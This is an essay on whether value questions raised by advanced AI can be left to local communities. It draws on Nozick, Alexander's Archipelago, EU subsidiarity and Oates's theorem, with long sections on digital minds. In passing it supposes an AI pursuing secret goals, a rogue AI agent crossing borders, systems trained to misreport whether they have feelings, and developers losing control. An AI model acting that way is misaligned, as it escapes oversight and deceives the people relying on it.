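# Value questions raised by advanced AI that cannot be settled locally

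## What does it mean to settle AI's value questions locally?

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is research that tries to make AI systems behave as people want them to. One of its aims is intent-aligned AI, which tries to do what the people it serves want and leaves the choice of goals to them. If a hospital asked such a system to plan its operating schedule, the system would try to produce a good one and would not secretly pursue goals of its own. Building systems that reliably behave this way is an unsolved technical problem.

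Solving intent alignment would still leave people to decide what to ask AI for. Part of that decision depends on value questions, which are questions about what is good, right or permissible that facts alone do not answer. An intent-aligned AI could help by setting out arguments or predicting consequences, but it could not impose its own answer, because intent alignment leaves the choice of ends to the people the AI serves. Those people may well face more value questions than they do now, since capable AI makes more things possible.

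Some of these questions look easy to divide up. Take the question whether schools should use AI tutors. One town may want a tutor for every child, while the next thinks that children should learn from adults they know. Research on test scores would inform both towns, but it could not tell either of them how much a human teacher's company is worth. Each can go its own way, and a family that dislikes the local answer can move. (Even here the border leaks a little, since pupils grow up and vote elsewhere.)

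The question of whether to create minds that can suffer seems different from the one about tutors. A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience. If a town built such minds and kept them in misery, they would suffer from a decision they had no part in, and they might have no way to leave. People in other towns might also consider it their business. Few people would let a town council decide both questions on the same terms, though explaining exactly what separates them takes some care.

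Localism is the view that communities should settle value questions for themselves unless there is a special reason for a common rule. A community here is any group able to set binding rules for its members, such as a town, a state or a newly founded settlement. Localism is close to subsidiarity, the principle that a decision belongs to the lowest level able to take it effectively, but the two can differ. Even if a higher authority could handle school policy well, a localist would still want a reason for it to do so.

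### Nozick's framework and Kukathas's islands

The best-known modern version of the proposal comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who closed *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a chapter on a "framework for utopia". Most of the book defends the minimal state, which only protects life, liberty, property and contract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick meant the closing chapter to show that such a state could be inspiring as well as legitimate.

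Nozick began with a thought experiment in which a person imagines a world to live in, along with its inhabitants. Every rational inhabitant can also imagine another world and leave for it, as can those in the further worlds. Many of the worlds will empty out. A world is stable only if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world that they would rather join. In Nozick's game-theoretic terms, if A is the set of people in a stable association, then A contains no smaller group S whose members would all be better off in an association of their own, since such a group would secede.

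It follows that nobody can found a stable world in which they rule as an exploiting monarch, because the subjects would all do better in the same world without the monarch. It also follows that associations will compete for members much as firms compete for workers. An association gains from admitting a newcomer only if the newcomer brings its members at least as much as they give up, and rival associations will bid up to that limit. Nozick concluded, by an argument he called intuitive and did not prove, that each person would receive their marginal contribution unless all the members had agreed on some other way of sharing. In this model, a member's only protection against a community's rules is exit, which means leaving for another community.

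The real-world counterpart of Nozick's model is a wide range of communities that people can reshape, leave, or join if the members accept them. He listed four ways in which the real world falls short of the model. People cannot create like-minded neighbours at will. Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes time and money. Some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Communities also impinge on one another, so they need self-defence and some way of settling disputes.

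That last difference matters most for AI. In the model, one association can affect another only by drawing away its members. Real communities also produce spillovers, meaning their choices affect outsiders who had no part in them. The model assumes a world without pollution or weapons, so its results can't be used to decide how to handle either.

Nozick allowed communities to be as strict as they liked within their own borders. They could restrict books and sexual conduct, or insist on equal sharing with no opting out, although he thought that a state had no right to do these things. He reserved three tasks for a central authority: preventing communities from seizing one another's people or goods, judging conflicts that they cannot settle peacefully, and enforcing each person's right to leave. He left several hard cases open. Someone might leave to escape punishment, or after a community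 had paid for their education on the understanding that they would stay and use it. Parents might want their children never to learn that a very different community exists a hundred miles away.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas gave this family of views its usual image in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), which pictures a free society as many islands in a sea of mutual toleration. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas expressly denied Nozick's claim that the framework holding the communities together is equivalent to the minimal state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick was not explicit about which norms the framework enforces, so readers have to presume that they are the minimal state's norms of freedom, property and contract, except where members gave up those rights on joining a community. The dispute matters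 because someone has to choose norms that bind everyone, and a person could like the idea of many communities but reject these norms.

### Alexander's Archipelago and what its government keeps

Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Slate Star Codex, arrived at a similar design from a problem with liberalism's harm principle, the rule that people may do as they wish so long as they harm nobody else. His *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) separates a strict reading of the principle from a loose one. The strict reading counts only violence and theft as harm. This seems too narrow, because a tobacco billboard neither injures nor robs anyone, yet it may lead more people to smoke. The loose reading also counts indirect harms, which lets every faction, from opponents of gay marriage to opponents of religious schools, describe whatever it dislikes as damage to society and demand a ban.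 Alexander complains that arguments about indirect effects never end. Religious freedom worked because it let Catholics and Protestants live together without first deciding who was right.

He then imagined a wizard who reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Each colony typically has a charter and invites only people who agree with it. Religious conservatives found one colony, believers in unregulated capitalism found another, and people who want to lose weight found a third that bans leaving open boxes of doughnuts out.

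The wizard soon finds that the islands need a common government, which Alexander calls UniGov. It keeps five matters for itself:

- UniGov forbids communities to make war on one another, and a military that all of them fund stops any invader.
- It stops spillovers. If some islands' carbon emissions threaten others through global warming, UniGov makes them cut the emissions, by force if they refuse.
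- It blocks unwanted media. Each community decides how much contact it wants with outside information, and no other community may broadcast at it or import televisions into it against its wishes.
- It protects children and exit. Anyone can walk into a UniGov embassy and get free passage to another island, and UniGov destroys any city that tries to hold people back. It also enforces strict laws on child-rearing, and a UniGov representative teaches every child about the other communities and how to reach them.
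- It taxes people who move to avoid costs. Parents might use the excellent schools of a high-tax island and go home once their children have grown up. UniGov charges them a higher rate even in their new home.

UniGov also runs a capital that admits anyone, as a neutral option. In a later aside, Alexander adds taxes that redistribute money from richer communities to poorer ones.

Alexander's founding sketch of the Archipelago already has a global agenda, meaning the questions that still need a decision binding all communities after each community has settled its local ones. Most of these are value questions. Somebody must decide how much warming one island may inflict on another, and what a child has to know before her staying counts as free. Alexander wants the compulsory class to give children "a basic non-brainwashed view of the world", but the islanders left because they disagree about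 what such a view contains. The rules on child-rearing alone would reach into every household with children, although he describes UniGov as doing very little.

A pseudonymous critic on the forum LessWrong pressed this point in *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*. The critic argues that the islands are largely irrelevant because the government decides everything important, and that Alexander never explains who controls its army, who writes the curriculum, or why islanders should enjoy paying taxes to a body in which they have no say. Other forum members replied that the Archipelago is a model for thinking about choices, not a blueprint. That reading is fair, since Slate Star Codex presents the idea as a pure case for comparison, and Alexander concedes that the world has no empty frontier and that few Americans move for political reasons even when they easily could.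 The question of control remains, though, because any real step towards an archipelago would need some body to do UniGov's work, and people would have to decide who runs it. Whether an agenda of this size defeats localism is a separate question.

### Disagreement, experiment and consent

Localists give three main reasons for their view. The first is that people disagree about values and will continue to. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) apply this reason to AI in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They argue against what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational agents would end up agreeing on a single correct set of beliefs and values if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability and were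 free from bias and coercion. They argue that much alignment research relies on this assumption. Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to guide AI by what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. Mathematicians who replace that postulate get a different but consistent geometry. Similarly, a theorist who drops convergence gets a different approach to AI safety, one that treats disagreement as normal and aims to keep it from turning into destructive conflict. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that many disagreements survive more education, information and time to think. They add that cultures differ even over what makes an argument convincing. Some look to repeatable tests, some to sacred texts and some to the wisdom of elders.

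A defender of convergence can accept all of this evidence, because it concerns people in actual conditions, while the axiom concerns ideal conditions that nobody has observed. Leibo and colleagues call the axiom "optional and doubtful" but do not claim to have refuted it. That weaker claim is probably enough for the localist, since communities have to make their decisions long before any ideal conversation ends.

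Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles in place of one set of values for every AI system. Contextual grounding gives a system information about where it is operating and for whom. Community customization lets communities shape the norms of the systems they use. Continual adaptation keeps a system learning from approval and disapproval as norms change. Polycentric governance spreads decisions over several overlapping centres of authority, from individual users and app developers to platforms and regulators.

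The quilt is also a form of localism, but its communities overlap and constantly press their norms on outsiders, whereas Alexander's islanders live apart. For example, a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, or an environmental group lobbies for rules that will bind every firm in the country. Leibo and colleagues regard such claims as ordinary business for courts, legislatures and negotiators, and don't expect anyone to emigrate over them.

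They also keep a fair amount common to all communities. The company that supplies a base model maintains fundamental safety guardrails beneath every customized version, and communities customize only within broader limits set by society. Institutions must prevent any single party, human or machine, from gathering overwhelming power. They argue that even preventing human extinction, a very widely shared aim, becomes contentious once somebody has to say which near-term sacrifices are acceptable and which aspects of human life to preserve. They don't assume that people will converge on factual questions either, though they grant that better information can settle some disputes. This creates a difficulty for any localist who borrows the argument, because communities that cannot agree on the facts will struggle to agree that a spillover has occurred.

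Disagreement alone does not justify localism, because a country with one legislature also manages disagreement without resolving it, by voting. The localist needs a reason for making decisions at a more local level, which the second and third arguments provide.

The second argument is that settling questions locally allows experiment. Nozick contrasted design devices, in which planners work out the best society and then build it, with filter devices, which generate many candidates and eliminate the failures. He found it incredible that one society could be best for everyone, and even more incredible that anyone now knew enough to describe it. Under the framework, people try communities out, abandon or amend the ones that disappoint them, and copy the ones that work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a discovery procedure and likens it to John Stuart Mill's "experiments in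 living". The approach suits AI tutors well, because ten school districts could adopt ten policies and compare results after five years. The argument assumes that a failed experiment mainly harms the people who chose it, and that they can stop it.

Consent is the third reason. If people accept a charter knowingly and can leave, it can impose burdens that no government could justly impose on the unwilling. Slate Star Codex adds that employers whose workers can get a free ticket out will have to treat them better, so exit also helps those who stay. Survey & Range, a blog that groups Nozick, Kukathas and Alexander together, describes consent as both essential to archipelago schemes and a serious complication for them.

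People who want to bind others complicate local settlement. Nozick distinguished existential utopians, who want their kind of community to exist somewhere, from missionary utopians, who hope to persuade everyone to join it, and imperialistic utopians, who would force everyone in. His framework has room for all but the imperialists. Nozick had said that his case for the framework did not depend on his moral arguments for liberty, but excluding the imperialists seems to require those arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he could instead argue that nobody has good grounds for imposing a society, since nobody knows which one is best. That argument works against someone with a complete plan for humanity. It works much less well against someone who wants a single prohibition, such as a ban on creating minds in order to torment them, because a person can be quite sure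 the ban is right without knowing which society is best.

The other complication is that some members never consented. A child is born under a charter that she did not sign, which is why Alexander makes children UniGov's most important task. A digital mind would be in a similar position, and possibly a worse one. Nozick noticed that a founder in his model could imagine inhabitants whose greatest wish was to live in the founder's world, even as abject slaves. The right to leave would not protect them, because they would never use it. Nozick excluded such cases by stipulation, but a community that designed digital minds might be able to give them that wish.

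## When can a question not be settled locally?

Localists accept a common rule when there is a special reason for one, so their view is only as clear as their account of what makes a reason special. Disagreement alone can't be such a reason, since people disagree about almost everything and localism is meant to let them. Lawyers and economists have each developed a test for when to move a decision to a higher level. Neither group had AI in mind, but both tests apply to it fairly well.

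### Subsidiarity in European law

The best-known legal test is Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union (1992). Where the EU lacks exclusive power, it may act only if its member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objectives of the proposed action themselves, whether nationally, regionally or locally, and if the EU can achieve them better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action". The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity*, a short guide to the article, calls these conditions necessity and added value.

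Both conditions have to hold. A ministry has no claim to take over schools that a town runs well enough, even if it would run them slightly better. Nor should it take over a task that towns fail at if it would fail too. Article 5(4) also requires proportionality, which means EU action may not go further in content or form than its objectives require. A question can therefore pass the test and still move only partly to the higher level.

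The use of AI tutors can be settled locally, because a town can decide by itself how its children learn. Engineered diseases seem to require a wider decision. A town that wants to keep its residents healthy can forbid its own laboratories to design them, but the ban won't stop a laboratory elsewhere.

Whether a question can be settled locally depends largely on how people describe the objective. A town can provide good schooling for its own children, but it cannot provide equal schooling for every child in the country. Someone has to choose between those aims before judging whether local action is enough, and that choice is itself a value question. In 2016, for example, fourteen chambers of national parliaments, from eleven countries, objected that a revision of the EU's rules on posted workers (employees whom a firm sends temporarily to another member state) breached subsidiarity. The European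 Commission applied the same treaty article but kept its proposal, arguing that posting workers crosses borders by definition.

The courts have done little to make the test more precise. The European Parliament cites its own 2021 working paper, which found that the EU's Court of Justice had never struck down a measure for breaching subsidiarity. This may be because EU lawmakers respect the principle, or because judges give them a lot of leeway. The guide confirms that the EU's institutions have wide discretion here, so the record is weak evidence that the test restrains anyone. The test is still useful because it sets out what someone who wants a common rule has to show.

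### Oates's decentralization theorem

The economist Wallace Oates gave the other test in 1972. His theorem concerns public goods, such as street lighting, which everyone in a community consumes at the same level. Suppose a central government could not provide the good more cheaply, and nobody outside a community gains or loses from the level provided there. Then letting each community have the level that is efficient for its own members is at least as good as imposing any single level on all of them. A community for which the uniform level is best can still choose it, and every other community can do better.

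The economist Marko Koethenbuerger points out that the argument also relies on the unstated assumption that the centre does not respond to differences in what communities want. A centre that tailored its policy to each place could match the local results and also account for effects on outsiders, so the theorem would give no reason to prefer local decisions.

Localists therefore need to explain why a central authority would not tailor its policy to each place. *Assignment of responsibilities and fiscal federalism* gives lack of information as the first reason, since a central agency struggles to learn what each place needs. Capable AI might make that information easier to collect, which would weaken this part of the localist case. Another reason is political, because a bare majority of regions in a central legislature can vote themselves benefits and spread the cost over everyone.

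*Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart 2024) reviews half a century of research on communities that affect one another. The usual result is that local choice is better when communities want different things and affect each other only a little, but a clumsy uniform policy can still be better if the effects are strong enough. So even when an effect crosses a border, its size has to be compared with what people would lose by giving up their own policy.

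### Six ways in which local settlement fails

Both tests are general and don't describe how local decisions go wrong. Local decisions can go wrong in at least six ways, which call for different remedies.

The most familiar case is a spillover, where one community's choices affect people elsewhere. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives patients false health information, the firm's own country can take legal action against it, but the law is unsettled on whether anyone can hold the American developer responsible. Spillovers can also be good, and then communities do too little of what produces them. For example, a state that pays for research on AI safety bears the whole cost, while every other state can read the results.

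In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. If each village on a low island maintains its own stretch of a sea wall, and one raises its stretch from four metres to six while its neighbour stays at three, nobody is better protected from flooding. An agreement among most communities brings most of the benefit when the problem is an ordinary spillover, but in a weakest-link problem an agreement that leaves out one community may bring none.

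Local rules may not keep out open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, that developers cannot recall such a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model. If ninety-nine communities forbid the release of a model with dangerous skills and the hundredth permits it, people in all hundred can download it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) concludes that national regulation may fail to manage AI's risks even inside the country that adopts it. A community can still reduce some of the harm by preparing its hospitals and protecting its networks.

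Common-pool resources, which are open to many users but where one user's share is lost to the others, raise a different difficulty. If two towns each decide that the same reservoir is theirs, at least one decision must fail, so deciding locally does not produce an answer. School policy does not have this problem, because two towns can choose different policies and both can take effect.

The body that provides one must cover everyone who draws on the resource, but it need not be global. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes how an Ohio electricity company told households to expect bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Ohio's utilities commission, a state body, responded by making large data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to twelve years. It is much harder to find a body short of a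 global one that covers everyone with a claim to an asteroid or an orbit.

Competition can keep a jurisdiction from acting on its own choice even when nothing harmful crosses a border. Agrawal and colleagues describe the standard case in economics. Because investors can move their capital, each jurisdiction keeps its tax on capital low to retain it, and all typically end up with too little money for public goods. Faivre and Cen see a similar risk for AI, since a tax on the electricity or water that data centres use may prompt companies to look for the cheapest jurisdiction or move their computing abroad. Bengio and colleagues extend the point to safety. A government may hesitate to slow its developers if it believes other governments are not taking comparable measures.

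Competition between communities sometimes removes rules that were not worth keeping. Nozick counted on communities to compete for members, and a town can learn from losing firms over a pointless regulation. One way to tell whether a strict rule is worth keeping is to ask whether the community would keep it if all the others adopted it too. If it would, competition is taking away a rule that its members want. Otherwise, the members have probably just found that the rule's drawbacks outweigh the value they placed on it.

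Localists rely on members' freedom to leave to protect them from bad rules, but competition for those members can also make good rules harder to sustain. *Oates' Decentralization theorem with Imperfect Household Mobility* (Bloch and Zenginobuz, 2015) finds in a mathematical model that easier movement between communities strengthens the case for centralization, partly because it increases competition and lowers what local governments provide.

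A decision may affect beings that have neither voice nor exit, such as a digital mind that can't vote or leave. The harm might stay entirely inside the community, so a search for spillovers would miss it. Oates's theorem would also leave it out if nobody counted the digital mind as a resident, because the theorem adds up only the benefits to residents. Improving local democracy would help only if voters already believed that the digital mind was a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake.

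Exit is a matter of degree even for adult humans. In *Local Diversity and Polycentric Democracy*, Muldoon examines the assumptions behind economists' idea that people choose a town for its policies. About 20 percent of Americans moved house in a given year through the 1960s, a figure that has since fallen to about 10 percent. Only about 3.5 percent left their county. About one in five of those who said they wanted to move did so, and dissatisfaction with public services was the reason people gave least often. Muldoon adds that sorting can harm those who stay behind, as when richer towns outbid poorer ones for good teachers. If localists treated every imperfect exit as a reason for a common rule, they would have little left to decide locally. The special reason has to be a nearly complete absence of both protections, as with young children and perhaps digital minds.

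Finally, a question cannot be settled locally when a community's choice would permanently close options for everyone. A permanent choice can still be mostly local, as when a town cuts down its own oldest tree. But a community that releases an open-weight model or lets an engineered organism escape makes a permanent choice on behalf of others. Such choices undermine the argument from experiment, which depends on people being able to stop an experiment that fails. Ordinarily a society can leave a question to its towns and take it back if they handle it badly, but after an irreversible choice it may be too late. Global rules can raise the same problem, since a world authority that nobody could later amend would close more options than any town.

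One case can involve several of these ways. A disputed seventh is cross-border moral concern, when people care about what happens in another community even though it has no material effect on their own. It needs separate treatment because people have moral views about nearly everything their neighbours do, and if all of those views counted, almost no question could be settled locally.

### Where the five AI domains fall

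The table below rates how much each of the six ways matters in five areas where AI raises value questions. "Strong" means the way could by itself justify some common rule, if the facts are roughly as people fear. "Some" means it matters in certain cases, and a dash means it matters little. The ratings are judgements, and a reader could reasonably move several of them by a step.

| Domain | Spillover | Weakest link | Common pool | Competition | No voice or exit | Irreversible |
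|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | some | – | – | some | strong | some |
| Dangerous capabilities | strong | strong | – | some | – | strong |
| Space and shared resources | some | – | strong | some | some | strong |
| Persuasion | strong | – | – | some | some | some |
| Rules of AI development | strong | some | – | strong | – | some |

Dangerous capabilities have more strong entries than any other row, which fits the common intuition that no town should decide alone whether to publish instructions for causing a plague. Digital minds are unusual because their only strong entry is in the column where nothing has to cross a border, so a person who thinks that only spillovers can justify a common rule will see little reason for one here. Competition appears in every row but is strong only for the rules of AI development, where a strict community may lose the firms it wanted to regulate.

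The rating I would expect people to dispute most is the weakest link in AI development.

The case against settling a question locally would be strong if one careless developer could lose control of a system that then endangered everyone, and it would weaken if others could contain the damage.

### Why a global rule need not be uniform

Oates compared local choice with a single level for everyone, as public argument often does. An invented example shows what that comparison leaves out. Two communities regulate the same risky use of AI on a strictness scale from 0 to 10. The lax community wants a 2 and the strict one wants an 8. Each community's loss is the square of the difference between the rule it has and the rule it wants, so a rule 3 units off means a loss of 9. The strict community also loses 6 from spillover for each unit the lax community's rule falls below 8.

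| Arrangement | Lax community's loss from its rule | Strict community's loss from its rule | Spillover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local choice (2 and 8) | 0 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Uniform rule (5 and 5) | 9 | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| Minimum standard of 5 (5 and 8) | 9 | 0 | 18 | 27 |

Local choice gives both communities the rule they want, but the harm from spillover is 36. A uniform rule at the midpoint halves that harm, but the gain is lost because both communities must live under a rule they dislike. A minimum standard, which sets a common lower limit and leaves communities free above it, does better than either. It raises the lax community to 5 and lets the strict one stay at 8, where its strictness harms nobody.

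The best uniform rule is 6.5 rather than the midpoint, but its total cost, 31.5, is still higher than the minimum standard's. This result depends on the size of the spillover. If the damage were 12 per unit, the best minimum standard would be 8, and both communities would have the same rule.

"Global" describes who has to take part in a decision, not how similar their rules must be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* argues that coordination on catastrophic risks does not require identical regulation everywhere, but does require attention to the gaps that cross-border development and use create. Similarly, under the EU law principle of proportionality, a uniform rule goes further than necessary if a minimum standard would be enough.

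The lax community may still object, because it loses 9 under the minimum standard and gets nothing in return, while the strict community gains 18. If the strict community paid it 12 to accept the standard, both would be better off than under local choice, the lax community by 3 and the strict one by 6. Agrawal and colleagues describe a related remedy called a matching grant, in which a central government pays part of the cost of a local service at a rate that reflects the benefit to outsiders. In some models, communities reach an efficient result through voluntary payments, without a central government. Agrawal and colleagues think these may be exceptions to the general view that spillovers cause inefficiency. This leaves open the moral question of whether people should have to pay a neighbour to stop harming them.

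A minimum standard suits cases in which more care by one community hurts no other. It helps much less with a common-pool resource such as an asteroid, because requiring a minimum level of care in mining does not settle who gets the asteroid. The communities need a way to divide the resource or share its proceeds.

### What international coordination offers and costs

Bengio and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to current AI. Companies often develop a system in one country and deploy it in others, so it may cause harm far from where it was built. A few models, mostly from the United States and China, support applications in health care, finance and education around the world, and a fault in one model can affect every application that relies on it. Many communities therefore live with design choices they had no part in.

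According to the report, countries will find it harder to deal with four problems without strong coordination: harms that cross borders, firms that move to escape strict rules, large gaps between governments in their capacity to regulate, and incompatible national standards that split markets or make safety measures less effective. The first two amount to spillovers and competition. The last two are more practical, and a country could suffer from them even if everyone agreed about values.

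Bengio and colleagues give almost equal space to the drawbacks of coordination. It limits national sovereignty and reduces experiments with different regulations. Negotiations can drag on when countries' priorities and values differ, and common rules can leave governments less room to adapt to their own culture, economy and institutions. Sovereignty, experimentation and room to adapt are much the same goods that localists want to protect. The report makes no specific policy recommendations and leaves open where coordination is necessary and what form it should take.

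The invented example shows roughly how to weigh such costs. Moving from local choice to the minimum standard saved 9. If negotiating and enforcing the standard cost the two communities more than that, they would do better to accept the spillover.

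## May each community decide which digital minds to create and how to treat them?

The two communities in that example wanted different rules but agreed that the spillover hurt somebody. Communities that disagree about digital minds may not agree on that. Suppose one town runs ten thousand simulated clerks around the clock and deletes each of them at the end of its shift. People in the next town may see ten thousand killings a day, while the clerks' owner thinks he is closing programs he no longer needs. Both towns can accept the harm principle and still disagree about whether it forbids this, because the principle doesn't specify who counts as someone who can be harmed.

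The strict reading of the principle counts only violence and theft as harm, so it avoids most arguments about indirect effects. It doesn't avoid the argument over digital minds, because deleting a digital clerk is violence only if the clerk is a moral patient.

### Why evidence may not end the dispute

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress would bring, gives little reason to expect that science will soon settle which of the towns is right. Nobody knows the criteria for consciousness even in biological creatures, so companies will probably build vast numbers of AI systems before anyone knows whether those systems feel anything. Asking the systems won't help much, because companies can train them to give the answer that suits the business. A firm that sells artificial companions wants them to behave as if they had feelings, while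 a firm that sells artificial workers would rather they denied having any.

Better science might also fail to persuade people. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) describes a poll by Ladak and Caviola in which about 25 percent of respondents thought that AI could ever have real feelings, 44 percent thought it impossible and 31 percent were unsure. Ladak and Caviola then asked people to imagine that all relevant experts were sure that some very human-like systems had experiences. Most respondents still doubted that the systems would experience much.

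Some people base their view on religion rather than science. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), when the sponsor of an Ohio bill on AI was asked how he could be confident that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the doctrine that humans bear God's image. Laboratory results are unlikely to change his mind, and localism is meant to accommodate convictions like his.

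Even towns that agreed about consciousness could disagree about what harms a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that if companies replaced digital minds the way they now replace old software, enormous numbers of minds could live briefly and then make way for newer ones on the same hardware. One town may think deletion is harmless if a copy is saved, since somebody can restore the mind later. Another may think deletion cuts short what could have been a very long life.

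### Minds that travel as data

Letting each community act on its own view is harder because digital minds may not stay where people make them. They are software, and Shulman and Bostrom stress how quickly anyone with enough hardware could reproduce them. Population growth that takes humans centuries could happen within a small part of one lifetime. A community that creates a single digital mind has therefore also created a template for more, which may be hard to keep from spreading.

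In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that software piracy could amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. Imagine that a thief copies a digital citizen of a protective community and runs the copy in a place where the law treats it as a program. Unlike in an ordinary kidnapping, nobody is missing, because the original is still at home. But the copy remembers being a citizen and is now property. The protective community can punish the thief if it catches him, but it has no power over what happens to the copy.

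Digital minds might also cross borders on their own initiative. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the question of whether a country must hand over an AI agent that has gone rogue and entered from elsewhere. The question becomes much harder if the country it left considers it stolen equipment and the country it reached considers it a refugee. Before the Civil War, the US Constitution required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery in other states, so the disagreement over slavery stopped being local whenever someone escaped across a state line. Digital minds may never have a comparable claim, but a federation that lets its members decide their status will still need a rule for those that move between members.

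Developers can move too. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, compares the problem to tax evasion. If some countries impose strict safety standards on AI research, companies can move it to countries with low standards and little political transparency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that even if no company moved, a country that protects digital beings by law may grow more slowly than one that doesn't. The countries with the weakest protections would then end up with a larger share of the world economy and of its digital minds.

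Caviola and Saad asked experts where producers would make digital minds ten years after the first one. The median estimates were 40 percent in the United States, 30 percent in China, and 10 percent each in Europe and everywhere else. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore cover most of the production, at least at the start. However, some participants expected companies to produce digital minds wherever labour, energy or infrastructure was cheap. A few mentioned the oceans and outer space, partly because regulation there might be lighter. A strict agreement between the two countries would make such places more attractive.

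### Exit for a being that someone can copy

Alexander's islanders can protect themselves by walking into an embassy. To leave, a digital mind would need hardware at its destination, someone to pay for electricity, and a network connection that its owner probably controls. Bostrom and Shulman worry that people could create, imprison, mistreat and kill digital minds inside a single computer without anyone outside noticing. They suggest that digital minds may need something like child protective services.

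Copying also complicates a digital mind's right to leave a community. If the mind sends a copy of itself to a kinder community, the original stays behind. If the owner lets the mind go, the owner could still keep a backup and run it later. A right to leave would have to include a right to leave no copies behind, and nobody could enforce that without searching the owner's computers.

Consent gives little protection either. Once designers can choose what a mind wants, they could create minds like Nozick's contented slaves, whose greatest wish was to stay. Bostrom and Shulman add that copying makes the problem worse, because one unusually compliant mind that agreed to bad terms could multiply into a vast exploited class if employers wanted such workers. A ban on designed preferences wouldn't solve this because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences,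 and there may be no natural default as there is with a child. Bostrom and Shulman therefore also consider how the mind's life is likely to go, and think people should try not to create one that will probably be miserable, even if it would be glad to exist.

For these reasons, Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. This conclusion should trouble a localist. To limit the intrusion, they imagine a digital inspector, with public source code, that would have full access to a machine, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memory of the visit. Nobody has built such an inspector, and they concede that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. Without inspection, a common rule would depend on owners' honesty, but inspection on this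 scale would need an authority with far more reach than UniGov's embassies.

### Votes and money that follow numbers

A community's decision to let digital minds vote stops being a local matter when the community belongs to a larger body that gives more populous members more votes. Suppose a federation has three communities with a million voters each, and one of them creates eight million digital citizens who can vote. Its share of the federation's votes rises from 33 percent to 82 percent, even though the number of voters in the other two stays the same.

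Shulman and Bostrom note that if digital minds became a large majority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to political control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a rule of one vote for each running AI would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Denying digital minds the vote wouldn't fully solve the problem. Seats in the US House of Representatives, for example, are divided among the states by number of residents, including children and foreigners who cannot vote. A state that counted its digital minds as residents could therefore gain seats even if none of them could vote.

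One way to stop citizens from gaining votes by copying themselves is to split each citizen's vote equally with its copies, so that a citizen who makes three copies leaves each of the four with a quarter of a vote. To test whether this rule discriminates against machines, Shulman and Bostrom ask whether people would accept it for humans with the same powers. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would probably limit how often they did it. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably prevent elections from being decided by who could afford the most duplicates.

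I find the test persuasive for exact copies, but a producer could get around vote-sharing by making each mind slightly different. Bostrom and Shulman make a broader claim that avoids this problem. They argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. The federation could adopt a still narrower common rule, under which each community could enfranchise whomever it liked at home, so long as new minds didn't add to its weight in shared decisions. How to divide that weight among communities is a separate problem.

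Shared money raises the same difficulty. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, digital minds would have a strong claim to any common fund spent where it did the most good. Shulman and Bostrom expect that a fast-growing digital population would drive even an equal basic income below what a human needs to survive. Alexander's tax on richer islands for the benefit of poorer ones would give any island an incentive to become poor per head by copying its inhabitants.

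### How soon, and how many

These problems are urgent only if digital minds may arrive soon and in large numbers. Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts about this in February and March 2025. They recruited the experts through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI research and policy organisations and professional contacts, and also approached people who had written about consciousness and AI welfare. The group included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 people in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics.

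The median participant gave a 20 percent chance that someone would create a digital mind by 2030, 40 percent by 2040 and 50 percent by 2050. These estimates are only for minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already considered digital minds plausible or important. Most participants reported some connection to effective altruism, LessWrong or AI safety, communities that tend to take the idea seriously.

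A separate survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues provides a partial check on this bias. The 582 AI researchers surveyed gave a median estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and members of the American public gave 30 percent. The similarity is mildly reassuring, although the questions differed and no group could test its guess against anything. Even if the true chance by 2030 were 5 percent, communities would still have reason to discuss the rules beforehand.

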